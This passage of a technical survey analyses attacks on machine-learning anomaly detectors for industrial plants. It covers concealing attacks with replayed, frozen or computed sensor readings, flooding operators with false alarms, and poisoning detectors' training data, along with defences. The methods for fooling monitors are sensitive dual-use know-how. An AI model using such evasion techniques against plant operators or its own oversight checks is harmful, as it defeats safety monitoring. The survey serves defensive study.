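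The fairest comparison is between the unconstrained attacker and the white-box ConAML attacker, since both know the model. The detectors caught the unconstrained attacker 0% of the time and the constrained one at most 2%. The constraints mainly shrank the false data, by 12% to 41% on the grid and by about three quarters on SWaT. The black-box search took at most 0.45 seconds on SWaT, fast enough to finish before the next row of data.

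The SWaT result is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues trained that detector to tell normal readings from readings with random noise added, not from real attacks. Their three relations link flow meters only to other flow meters, so the experiment did not test a mass balance that includes a tank level. Surprisingly, with seven meters, the detector caught the black-box attacker only 1.1% of the time, but caught an attacker who could see every reading, and so had more information, 89.3% of the time when that attacker did not know the model. Apparently a perturbation made to work on many samples transferred better than one tailored to a single sample.

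*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) uses penalties instead. The method minimizes the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for each violated relation and a further penalty while the classifier is still correct. It periodically raises the penalties for unmet conditions. This works for any differentiable relation, including nonlinear ones such as a limit on the ratio of two readings. The attacker has white-box access, and an attack counts as a success only if the classifier is wrong and every relation holds.

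With a separate perturbation for each row and an L2 limit of 0.4, the method succeeded on 91.2% of SWaT rows and 25.6% of WADI rows. PGD, which ignores the relations, succeeded on 32.8% and 1.0%. When one perturbation had to work for all rows, the method's success rates were 49.6% and 12.2%, compared with 10.7% and 1.1% for ConAML. So ConAML's low rates were partly due to its weaker search, not just the constraints. The constraints seem to give more protection on WADI, where a much larger genetic search also reached only 28.0%. But Nishad and colleagues don't report how often their method would have fooled the classifiers without constraints, so it's unknown how much the constraints lower its success rate.

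The attacked rows were all normal, so these successes are false alarms rather than hidden attacks. The constraints on SWaT and WADI did not come from physics.

### Learned correlations are not physical laws

Nishad and colleagues derived their SWaT and WADI constraint from the data. They looked for a list of weights c such that the weighted sum of readings, xᵀc, stays near zero for normal rows. The average sum was about 17 times higher for anomalous SWaT rows than for normal ones, so it captures something about the plant. Their constraint allows a perturbed row's sum to be at most one standard deviation above the normal average. If the sums follow a bell curve, about one in six genuine normal rows breaks that rule. A sum far below the average passes, even though it is just as abnormal.

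A mass balance holds whatever the plant is doing, but a correlation found in recorded data may not hold under other conditions. In the example tank, level and inflow rise together as long as the outflow is steady. If demand for water quadruples, the level falls even though the inflow is as high as before.

A perturbation can therefore preserve a correlation and still violate the physical law. Suppose CorrShift raises both the level and the inflow readings by 2% of their ranges, and the inflow meter's range is 0 to 2 litres per second. The constant shift doesn't change the level's measured rise of 18 millimetres per minute. But the inflow reading is 0.04 litres per second too high, which adds 2.4 litres to one side of the balance each minute and exceeds the tolerance of 2 litres.

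Li and colleagues found the same problem on the power grid. They tested an earlier attack that uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data, to make false readings look normal. The attack evaded the machine-learning detector every time, but over 90% of the readings it produced violated the electrical constraints, so the grid's older residual check would have removed them.

Defenders can make the same mistake. In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) rebuilt a detector that mines if-then rules from plant data and tested it on BATADAL. Its initial recall, the share of attack rows it flagged, was 0.47. Replacing every reading with its long-term average cut recall to 0.0005. The averaged readings never changed, so they contained no events to trigger a rule. In another test, recall fell to 0.05 because the false actuator states never occurred in normal data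 and so matched no rule. Erba and Tippenhauer could not reproduce the original detector's published results on SWaT and WADI, so their version may be weaker.

Even a real mass balance might not have caught the frozen plant. Over a long recording, a tank's average inflow and outflow are nearly equal, because otherwise it would overflow or run dry. A constant level with average flows therefore comes close to satisfying the balance.

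### When invariant checks protect a model

Studies of constrained data in general have reached different results on how well constraints protect a model. In one experiment in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), enforcing the constraints restored a model's accuracy by 34%. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) reports misclassification rates above 95% despite constraints, and about 50% when the attacker controlled only five random features. The results probably differ because the 2021 work moved finished adversarial examples to valid inputs, which can undo the error, while the 2020 work built the constraints into the search. PGD and the method of Nishad and colleagues differ in much the same way.

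Evading detection is much easier when the attacker can alter every reading in a relation. Erba and Tippenhauer also attacked a detector that uses three readings from a SWaT simulator, each at two moments 100 steps apart. It originally caught every attack. Its recall fell to 0.96 when they replayed old normal values for one reading, to 0.77 for two, and to zero for all three. The links across time also mattered. After they retrained the detector on single moments, holding the readings constant at their normal medians was enough to cut its recall from 0.99 to zero.

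True readings do not help a detector catch false ones, however, if it has no strong relation connecting the two. Erba and Tippenhauer cut the rule-mining detector's recall to 0.0137 by falsifying only 4 of 43 sensors, which left the other 39 readings true.

Missing instruments and loose tolerances weaken the checks further. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites an audit by Cho and colleagues in which mined invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of 36 physical attacks on SWaT. The missed attacks targeted stages without meters or stayed within normal noise. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a detector by Homaei and colleagues that uses the residuals of conservation laws as inputs and tolerates errors of 15% in the hydraulic parameters, which makes it practical for plants without exact pipe measurements. But if the tolerance comes from a wider alarm margin, an attacker can hide false readings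 within that margin.

It is still unclear how much a conservation law narrows the attacker's options in a real plant. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) says that nobody has measured this from the defender's side. Counting free numbers, as in the tank example, answers the question for exact linear laws but doesn't show how much damage the remaining perturbations can do.

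Operators can still add an invariant check to a learned detector with little effort. The check needs no examples of attacks, and a large residual points to the equipment involved. *PIA* (2026) aims to automate this by building detectors from residual expressions and naming the tank, pump, valve or junction responsible for each alarm. Operators can also use invariants to screen training data (see the section on corrupted training data).

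Li and colleagues suggest studying which sensor placements would tighten the attacker's constraints. In the tank example, a second inflow meter would be a good candidate, provided its readings don't pass through the same gateway as the first meter's.

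## Hiding an attack from an anomaly detector, or flooding it with false alarms

Many anomaly detectors for industrial plants work by reconstruction. The developer trains a neural network to reproduce normal sensor readings, and the detector raises an alarm when the network reproduces a row of data badly. This design needs no recorded attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging a plant. To avoid an alarm, an attacker has to find false readings that the network reproduces well.

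### From reconstruction error to alarm

Suppose a pipe has two flow meters, one after the other, with readings scaled from 0 to 1. In normal operation they nearly agree. An autoencoder typically compresses its input and then expands it. A minimal one for these meters could compress the two readings to their average and output that average twice. If the meters read 0.50 and 0.52, the output is 0.51 for both. Each output differs from its reading by 0.01, so the mean squared error is 0.0001.

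Now an intruder opens a drain valve between the meters, and the second reading falls to 0.30. The network outputs 0.40 for both readings. Each error is 0.10, so the mean squared error rises to 0.01. With an alarm threshold of 0.0004, the detector easily catches the intrusion.

For n readings xᵢ and network outputs x̂ᵢ, the score is

ε = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

and the detector raises an alarm if ε exceeds a threshold θ.

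In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) attacked a published detector of this kind. Its designers set θ at the 99.5th percentile of the errors on normal training data, so one training row in 200 lies above it. The detector averages the error over several rows to keep such rows from causing alarms, covering 60 seconds on WADI and 45 minutes on BATADAL.

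Averaging also dilutes short attacks. In the two-meter example, one row with an error of 0.01 among 59 rows with 0.0001 gives an average of about 0.00027, which is below the threshold. A second such row would set off the alarm.

When attacks were not concealed, the detector had a recall of 0.68 on WADI and 0.60 on BATADAL, so it missed at least three attack rows in ten. It also flagged about 1% of normal rows. WADI has one row per second, so that is about 14 minutes of false alarms a day.

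### Concealment and alert fatigue

An attacker can conceal a real attack from an anomaly detector by making the attack data look normal. An attacker can also aim to set off so many false alarms that operators can no longer pick out the true ones, which Ghosh and colleagues call alert fatigue.

In the two-meter example, the detector raises no alarm as long as the readings are within 0.04 of each other. To hide the open drain, the attacker has to raise the second reading from 0.30 to 0.46, or move each reading 0.08 toward the other. To set off a false alarm on the healthy pipe, the attacker only has to raise the second reading from 0.52 to just above 0.54 and hold it there. The false alarm needs an eighth of the change because the healthy pipe is already close to the threshold, while the open drain puts the readings far past it. A physical attack with a smaller effect on the readings would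 be easier to hide.

Recall is the share of attack rows that the detector flags, so an attacker who hides every attack row brings it to zero. False alarms lower precision, the share of flagged rows that belong to an attack. Recall alone can mislead, since a detector that flags every row has a perfect recall of 1 despite its false alarms.

Precision can be poor even without an attacker. One detector that Ghosh and colleagues tested on BATADAL had a precision of 0.16 on unaltered data, so about five out of six flagged rows were false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure how operators react to false alarms, so their results don't show how many more it would take before operators stop responding.

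### Replayed, frozen and random readings

Replaying old sensor readings is the simplest way to hide an attack, because it takes almost no computation and no knowledge of the detector. Erba and colleagues replaced current readings with ones from the same time of day a few days earlier. When they did this for every sensor, recall fell to zero on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI.

Replay often backfires when the attacker controls only some of the sensors, because the replayed readings may not match the real ones. On BATADAL, replaying 25 of the 43 signals raised the detector's recall to 0.94, from 0.60 with no concealment. In the two-meter example, if the attacker replays a reading of 0.70 from a busier day for the second meter while the first correctly reads 0.50, the error is 0.01, the same as for the open drain.

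A rough count suggests that this problem is worst when the attacker replays half the signals. If the attacker replays k of n signals, k·(n − k) pairs combine an old reading with a current one, and each such pair may contain a contradiction. The number of these pairs is largest at k = n/2 and drops to zero when the attacker replays every signal. The measured recall roughly follows this pattern, peaking at 25 of 43 signals on BATADAL and 30 of 82 on WADI.

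Erba and colleagues' conclusion that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the signals is a poor guide to whether a particular replay will be detected. In their own results on WADI, replaying 70 of 82 signals (85%) cut recall from 0.68 to 0.55, and replaying four well-chosen ones cut it to 0.44. On BATADAL, replaying all the signals of a single PLC reduced recall to 0.36. Those signals probably come from the same part of the network, so replaying them together would preserve most of the relations among them.

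Erba and Tippenhauer tried even cruder false data, including random noise and readings frozen at their long-term average. They attacked the rule-mining detector described in the previous section and two detectors that each watched a single sensor.

The first detector compresses a long stretch of recent readings to a point and measures how far that point lies from the centre of the normal ones. Readings frozen at the average land close to the centre, so recall fell from 0.63 to 0.06. Noise with the sensor's usual average and spread hid attacks equally well. The second detector predicts each reading from the previous 20 and adds up the prediction errors. A frozen signal is easy to predict, so recall fell from 0.28 to zero. Noise with the sensor's full spread raised recall slightly, to 0.31, because every jump produced a large prediction error. Noise with half the spread reduced recall to below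 0.01.

No real tank behaves like this, and Erba and Tippenhauer say a human operator would easily spot the false signals. The detectors had learned which values are common but not how the process moves from one value to the next. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt the second detector and estimated the first one's threshold from a published graph.

The detector from the previous section that compares three readings at two moments withstood both frozen values and noise. Its developers had trained it on normal data and simulated attacks, so either the simulated attacks or the comparisons could have protected it. Erba and Tippenhauer retrained the same type of detector on normal data alone, and it withstood the false data again. When they gave it readings from only one sensor at two moments, it missed every kind of false data. The protection therefore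 came from comparing several sensors over time, which a developer can do without examples of attacks.

### Computing false readings for a particular detector

An attacker with partial access can do better than replaying recorded readings by choosing values that fit the readings they can't change. Erba and colleagues tested two methods for choosing these values.

In the white-box method, the attacker has a copy of the detector and repeats four steps for each row of data:

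1. Run the copy and find the signal with the largest reconstruction error.
2. Try many values from that signal's normal range and keep the one that lowers the total error most.
3. If no value helps, move on to the signal with the next largest error.
4. Stop when the error falls below θ, or when a limit on the number of attempts runs out.

This search, known as coordinate descent, uses no gradients. On WADI, it took an average of 0.60 seconds per row, with a standard deviation of 0.41 seconds. WADI produces a row every second, so the search would probably take too long for some rows.

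The black-box method needs no copy of the detector. The attacker listens to normal traffic and trains an autoencoder on it. During the physical attack, they feed the true readings into this network and send on its output, which resembles normal operation. They round pump and valve states to permitted values and correct any readings that depend on them, such as the speed of a pump that is off. On a laptop, training for WADI took about eight minutes and processing each row took 5 milliseconds.

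The table gives the detector's recall on WADI, which was 0.68 before concealment.

| Signals the attacker can change | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Those of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

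The white-box attacker could cut recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering 4 of 82 signals. But the choice of signals favoured the attacker. For each physical attack, Erba and colleagues selected the signals that the method had changed most often when it could change any signal. A real intruder can alter only the signals that pass through the device they have broken into. The last row of the table is closer to that situation, and the white-box result there is the same.

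In most of these tests, the black-box attacker could read all the signals even when they could change only a few. When Erba and colleagues limited the attacker to reading and changing the signals of one PLC, the detector's recall fell to 0.45 on WADI and 0.39 on BATADAL, which was still more than half of its recall when the attacks were not hidden.

Withholding data from the attacker gave little protection. The black-box attacker reduced recall to 0.24 after training on a random tenth of the normal WADI recording, which was lower than after training on the whole recording. Erba and colleagues suggest that WADI is small and repetitive, so a fraction of it contains most of what there is to learn.

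The search keeps each value within its normal range, but it uses only the detector's own error to check whether the values are consistent with each other. If the detector has learned a relation between values poorly, the false readings can violate that relation. A separate mass-balance check might catch some of these readings, but Erba and colleagues did not test one.

Jia and colleagues also included a second defence, rule checkers based on 23 rules in SWaT's PLCs. These rules link sensor readings to actuator states. For example, a low tank level must be followed by an open valve. A gradient attack on the neural detector also alters the reported actuator states, which can break the rules, so ordinary gradient attacks had limited success when the rule checkers were active.

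Jia and colleagues first followed the neural detector's gradient to compute changes to the sensor and actuator values. They then used a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates its best candidates over many rounds, to find a combination of actuator states that the rule checkers would accept. Across SWaT and WADI, this lowered the detector's accuracy by about 50% on average while evading the rule checkers.

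In a live plant, each rejected guess could raise an alarm, so an attacker would probably need their own copy of the rule checkers to practise on. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the attacks included both concealment and false alarms. On the SWaT rows that Ghosh and colleagues used, missing every attack lowers accuracy by only 12 percentage points. If the mix of attack and normal rows was similar here, most of the lost accuracy must have come from false alarms.

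### Fourteen detectors and a shift of one per cent

Ghosh and colleagues tested CorrShift, their attack from the previous section, against 14 detectors, ten on SWaT data and four on BATADAL. The attacker needs only the detector's outputs. For each batch of rows, the attacker picks one sensor as the lead, shifts its readings upward, and shifts every other sensor's readings up or down according to their correlation with the lead. The attacker then queries the detector, repeats this with every other sensor as the lead, and keeps the version that causes the most detector errors. Ghosh and colleagues used 60-row batches on SWaT, each covering one minute, and shifted signals by 1% of their range. They left on-off actuators unchanged.

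The table shows eight of the 14 detectors. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. A support vector machine draws a boundary between normal and attack data, and naive Bayes combines the probabilities of individual features as if the features were independent.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Precision after | Recall after |
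|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.985 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.997 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.960 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 1 |
| Network behind a smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.978 | 0.674 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.844 | 0.502 | 0 | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.844 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.683 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
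| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.671 | 0.263 | 0.054 | 0.371 |

The support vector machine kept no robustness, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it and the network behind the filter as the two detectors that kept some. Its recall was 1 and its precision equalled the share of attack rows in the data, which means it flagged every row. An operator would learn nothing from its alerts, so the attacker has fully achieved the goal of alert fatigue.

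The network behind the filter did better, catching 98% of attack rows, up from 85% before the adversarial attack. But its alarms became much less useful. Its precision of 0.27 implies that it flagged about 37% of normal rows, up from 0.5%, which is roughly 22 minutes of false alarms in every normal hour.

Ghosh and colleagues think the filter dampened the shifts. It smooths each signal over 101 rows, while CorrShift can change direction after 60 rows, so opposite shifts in neighbouring batches would partly cancel. But a smoothing filter lets a constant offset through, so an attacker who kept the same shift for five minutes might get past it. The benchmark did not test this.

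The random forest's accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, because it means the detector called every normal row an attack and every attack row normal. This is surprising for such small changes. In the algorithm as Ghosh and colleagues describe it, the 1% refers to the signal's range within the batch. In the SWaT log from the first section, the tank level rose by 0.236 millimetres in one second. At that rate it rises by about 14 millimetres in a minute, and 1% of that is 0.14 millimetres, less than the level's normal change from one second to the next. Either these detectors are extremely brittle or the software applied larger shifts than the description implies. Ghosh and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can check.

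The benchmark also gives the attacker several advantages. The algorithm compares candidate shifts by counting errors against the true labels, so it automatically favors shifts that hide attack rows and raise false alarms on normal ones. This alone is not unrealistic, because a real attacker knows when their own attack is under way. The timing is a bigger problem, because a real attacker must choose the shift for the first row of a batch before the other 59 rows exist, while the algorithm has access to all 60 before choosing. The algorithm also queries the detector once for every possible lead sensor. Erba and colleagues rule out such queries in their black-box setting because a failed attempt may raise the alarm.

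Ghosh and colleagues place the attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, where false readings would affect the control logic. But their data are recordings, so no pump or valve can respond to the false readings. This limitation matters less for the experiments of Erba and colleagues, whose attacker alters only the data that the PLCs report to SCADA. The control logic never receives those false values, so a recording is a reasonable substitute for a live plant.

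Ghosh and colleagues computed FGSM and PGD attacks on a surrogate model, and these had less extreme results. FGSM reduced the random forest's accuracy to 0.45, and PGD, with the same loss function, reduced it to 0.68. Recall stayed near 0.71 for both, so these attacks mostly caused false alarms. The comparison with CorrShift is uneven because the limit on changes was a hundred times tighter for attack rows than for normal rows.

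PGD did less damage than FGSM, even though PGD is the stronger attack when the attacker has the real model. Its many small steps may have fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

### Whether false data made for one detector fools another

An attacker who can't copy or query the plant's detector has to rely on transfer. Erba and colleagues tested this on BATADAL by passing the output of the black-box autoencoder to two other types of detector, one recurrent and one convolutional, which they built from published descriptions. When the attacker controlled all 43 signals, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the recurrent detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one. With four signals, it fell to 0.38 and 0.50 respectively.

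This differs from the usual kind of transfer because the attacker did not use any detector to compute the false data, but only made it look like normal operation. The same false data worked on all three detectors, probably because they had all learned what normal operation looks like from the same plant.

Ghosh and colleagues tested transfer in the usual sense, between pairs of detectors in their benchmark. The figures are the share of perturbed rows that fooled the second detector.

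| Perturbation made for | Tried on | FGSM | CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network (SWaT) | Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Decision tree (SWaT) | Convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nearest neighbours (BATADAL) | Decision tree | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree (BATADAL) | Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.96 |

They attribute the low rate in the second row to the decision tree taking windows of four rows, while the convolutional network takes one row at a time. They conclude that mixing detectors with different time windows would make transfer harder.

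The detector may instead have called every row of data normal. Both figures in that row of the table are 0.1214 to four decimals, which is also the share of attack rows in the data, and a detector that called everything normal would be wrong on exactly that share. If so, the perturbations hid every attack and caused no false alarms, and the lowest figure in the table would represent complete success for an attacker who wants concealment. Separate figures for attack rows and normal rows would settle the question. Until someone publishes them, the result is weak support for using different time windows as a defence.

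### A test on a running plant

Erba and colleagues also ran their attacks on the physical WADI testbed. They trained the detector on 15 hours of normal operation, with 62 sensors sampled every 10 seconds, and averaged its error over five minutes. In seven hours of normal operation, the detector raised two false alarms, each lasting ten minutes.

They then manipulated actuators in five ways taken from the WADI dataset. The detector flagged four of the five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either the white-box search or the black-box autoencoder hid them. The black-box method again took about 5 milliseconds per row, far less than the ten seconds available.

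This test is stronger evidence than an experiment on a stored dataset because the physical process was real and the attacker had to compute false readings before knowing what would happen next. But it was a small test, in which concealment made a difference in only four cases, and three of those lasted four minutes or less. The attacker could also read and change every sensor, and simple replay works well under that condition too. Erba and colleagues simulated the last step, replacing the readings, so the test does not show that an intruder could take over 62 signals in WADI.

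### Adversarial training and other defences

Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training, the obvious defence, doesn't apply to reconstruction-based detectors. These detectors learn only from normal data, and the developer has no examples of attacks to perturb.

A developer who has recorded attacks can try retraining the detector on adversarial samples. Jia and colleagues did this and found that it generally did not help much unless the attack involved a large amount of noise. This is discouraging, because operators and simple limit alarms are most likely to notice large changes anyway.

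The benchmark of Ghosh and colleagues includes two adversarially trained detectors. The decision tree's accuracy under attack improved from 0.002 to 0.263 with the training, but about 19 out of 20 rows it flagged were still false alarms. Naive Bayes got worse, falling from 0.502 to zero. Oddly, the two naive Bayes versions have identical accuracy, precision and recall on unaltered data, so the training seems to have changed that detector very little. With only two detectors and an unexplained result for one of them, the benchmark can't show whether adversarial training works for plant data.

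Other measures have better support. Erba and Tippenhauer's experiments support using detectors that compare several sensors over time rather than detectors that watch one sensor, although even the best of the four detectors they tested failed when the attacker replayed all its inputs. Limiting how many signals pass through any one device also helps, as does authenticating the signals. In the WADI experiments, the detector's recall was 0.25 when the white-box attacker could change two signals and 0.07 when the attacker could change 15 or more. Since changing two signals was enough to hide most of the attack, a plant would have to protect nearly all its signals.

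Erba and colleagues assume a SCADA system that only monitors the plant, but a system could also test the sensors by sending small, unpredictable commands, such as a slight change in pump speed, and checking whether the readings respond. Replayed readings would not change in response to the commands. An attacker who adjusts live readings might be harder to catch, because the altered readings could still contain some of the true response.

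Developers can run some of these attacks themselves before installing a detector. Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding frozen, random and replayed readings to the standard attack datasets, which contain few examples of them. Replacing each sensor's readings with their average takes only a few lines of code, and that test alone would have exposed flaws in three of their four detectors.

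## Corrupting the data that detectors learn from

A detector that passes such tests before installation can still fall to poisoning later, when it learns from new data. Plants often retrain their detectors because normal operation drifts as pumps wear, demand changes and instruments get dirty. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* found that SWaT's chemical analysers shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between the normal recording and the attack recording, as reagents ran low and probes became fouled. With those signals included, and with a scaling fault in the software, a detector trained on the normal recording had an F1 score of only 0.27. Dropping the signals and fixing the fault raised it to 0.756. (F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either of them is low.)

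Labelling every new row by hand would take too long, so a retraining program may treat any row that raised no alarm as normal. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore influence what the detector learns. Controllers designed from recorded data have a similar weakness. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes false data that destabilize the closed loop without changing the anomaly score.

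### A limit that moves ten millimetres at a time

Suppose a detector monitors the level in one tank. Every week it sets a new alarm limit 10 millimetres above the highest level from the past week, excluding any reading that raised an alarm. The level normally peaks at 800 millimetres, so the limit is 810.

An attacker wants to report 900 millimetres without causing an alarm. In the first week they report a peak of 809, which raises the next limit to 819. In the second week they report 818, and the limit becomes 828. The limit rises by 9 millimetres a week and reaches 900 after ten weeks. Ignoring the rows that raised alarms doesn't help, because none of the false readings raised one.

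One false reading a week is enough here because the limit depends on the maximum. If the detector used the 99.5th percentile instead, the attacker would have to falsify up to one row in 200, or about 50 minutes of data a week. If it also retrained on a full year of data, each step would take up to 44 hours of false readings. Keeping old data slows the attacker but also makes the detector slower to accept a real change in the plant. An engineer could also set a ceiling that retraining cannot raise.

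### Poisoning a detector through one sensor

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, poisoned the training data of autoencoder-based detectors. Their attacker falsifies the readings of one sensor, which go to both the PLC and the detector. The attacker also knows the detector's parameters and when it retrains, which are strong assumptions.

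The attacker has a particular attack Xᵃ in mind, such as reporting a low level while a tank overflows, and looks for poisoned training data Dₚ that will hide it:

minimize L(Xᵃ, w*) over Dₚ, where w* minimizes the training loss on D ∪ Dₚ.

Here D is the genuine training data, w* is the set of parameters that the detector learns from D and the poisoned data, and L is the detector's reconstruction error on the planned attack. The poisoned data must not raise an alarm, or the detector would discard them. The retrained detector must also not raise alarms on normal data, or operators would notice.

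Kravchik and colleagues solved this in two ways. The first, interpolation, moves the false signal part of the way from normal operation towards the planned attack. If a copy of the detector accepts the result, the attacker adds it to the training data, retrains the copy and moves further. If not, the attacker tries a smaller step. The second, back-gradient optimization, works backwards through training to calculate how a change in the poisoned data would change the learned parameters.

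They tested both methods on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. Each poisoned sample had to cover at least one full cycle of the signal. The table shows how many of the seven attacks the poisoning hid and how many samples it took.

| Rows the detector reads at once | Interpolation: attacks hidden | Samples | Back-gradient: attacks hidden | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1–11 | 6 | 1 |
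| 10 | 6 | 1–31 | 5 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 | 4–35 | 5 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 | 5–39 | 4 | 9–11 |

Much of this success was due to a loose alarm threshold. For most of the attacks it was 0.2 on signals scaled to a range of 1, so the reconstruction could be off by a fifth of a sensor's range without raising an alarm. Three of the seven attacks were tested against a stricter threshold of 0.1, and these account for ten of the eleven failures in the table. Kravchik and colleagues found that a threshold as low as 0.05 caused no false alarms on SWaT, so a well-tuned detector would have been harder to poison than most of those they tested.

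Longer windows also helped, and going from one row to 40 lowered the average F1 score on all the SWaT attacks only slightly, from 0.846 to 0.824. A third defence runs a short-window and a long-window detector together and raises an alarm if either detects an anomaly. On synthetic signals, hiding an error of half the signal's range took 8 poisoned samples against the short-window detector, 5 against the long-window one and 62 against the pair. The pair only delayed the attack, but a long delay gives operators more time to notice it.

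The autoencoder's design imposed a limit similar to the fixed ceiling in the tank example. Normal readings lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the autoencoder's last layer can only output values between −1 and 1, so no amount of poisoning could teach it to reproduce values beyond −1 or 1. Within those limits, the attacks on synthetic signals eventually succeeded given unlimited time, but many needed several times as much poisoned data as the original training set contained. Supplying that much data would take so long that genuine drift might undo the attacker's work.

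### When the plant reacts to the poison

These tests used recordings and synthetic signals. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) added a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose twenty controllers react to sensor readings. The attacker aimed to force a shutdown without an early alarm.

The controllers made poisoning the detector much harder. A false flow reading makes a controller close a valve, which changes levels elsewhere, and the detector can register those changes. The attacker therefore needed one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. Poisoning also brought the plant closer to its safety limits, so a badly timed sample could shut it down before the detector had learned to treat the attack as normal.

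With both models, interpolation worked in all four scenarios, using 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Before poisoning, the planned attacks raised between 73 and 349 alerts. Afterwards, three raised none and the fourth raised 71, all immediately before the shutdown. But the attacker had trained the shutdown predictor on hundreds or thousands of simulated runs for each scenario. A real intruder would need a similarly faithful simulator of the target plant, because practising on the plant itself would expose them.

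Keeping the detector's design secret helps to some extent. In 70 test configurations, poisoned data made for the autoencoder never hid an attack from a convolutional detector. However, it reduced that detector's error by a comparable amount, so more poisoned data might have worked. Keeping only the window length secret would protect less, because poisoned data made for a short window usually worked on longer ones.

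### Attack rows in the normal training data

Training data can also become corrupted without any optimization. Someone may forget to label an attack, misalign its start and end times, or merge the wrong files into an archive of normal data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how eleven detectors cope with this on SWaT. They contaminated the normal training data in three ways:

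- Random injection adds attack rows chosen at random and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack rows closest to the average normal row.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal rows.

Each of the three types of contamination affected a number of rows equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. The last column below is the clean F1 score minus the largest drop across these twelve conditions.

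| Detector | How it judges a row | Attack rows missed, clean | F1, clean | F1, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30 rows | 20% | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training rows | 14% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training rows | 20% | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one row | 20% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
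| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 23% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the training data | 29% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Linear reconstruction | 31% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram | How common each reading is | 34% | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to clusters | 39% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate the row | 42% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
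| Robust covariance | Distance from a trimmed centre | 32% | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores all lost at least 0.30. Three of them fell to about 0.2, no better than the 0.22 they would score by flagging every row, given that about 12% of the rows are attacks. Very small amounts of contamination caused much of the damage. Random injection of 1% cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the recurrent autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44.

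The likely reason is that a neighbour-based detector needs only a few similar training rows to treat an attack as normal. A histogram or a PCA model summarizes the whole dataset, so a few bad rows barely affect it. However, the four most stable detectors missed between 29% and 42% of attack rows even with clean training data.

The way Ozbek and colleagues split the data probably exaggerates the weakness of the neighbour-based detectors. For most of the detectors, they assigned individual rows to training and test sets at random, so an attack row in the test set may come a few seconds after one in the contaminated training set. At the 1% level, the contaminating rows make up about one in every 20 attack rows in the dataset. The test therefore shows what happens when the same attack occurs again, as it would if someone deliberately poisoned the data to hide a particular attack. It provides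 less evidence about whether an old, mislabelled attack would hide a new one.

The results don't show that PCA withstands a skilled attacker. Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which designed poisoning was especially effective at distorting PCA-based detectors. Feature noise did little harm to any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one magnitude, with a standard deviation equal to 15% of each signal's own. They also set every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks, and many plants don't have such data.

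### Federated learning

A single plant records few attacks and a narrow range of normal operation. In federated learning, several sites train a shared model without sharing their data. A central server sends out the current parameters θ. Each site trains on its own data and returns only the change in parameters, Δᵢ. With m sites of equal weight, the simplest rule for combining the changes is

θ_new = θ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)/m.

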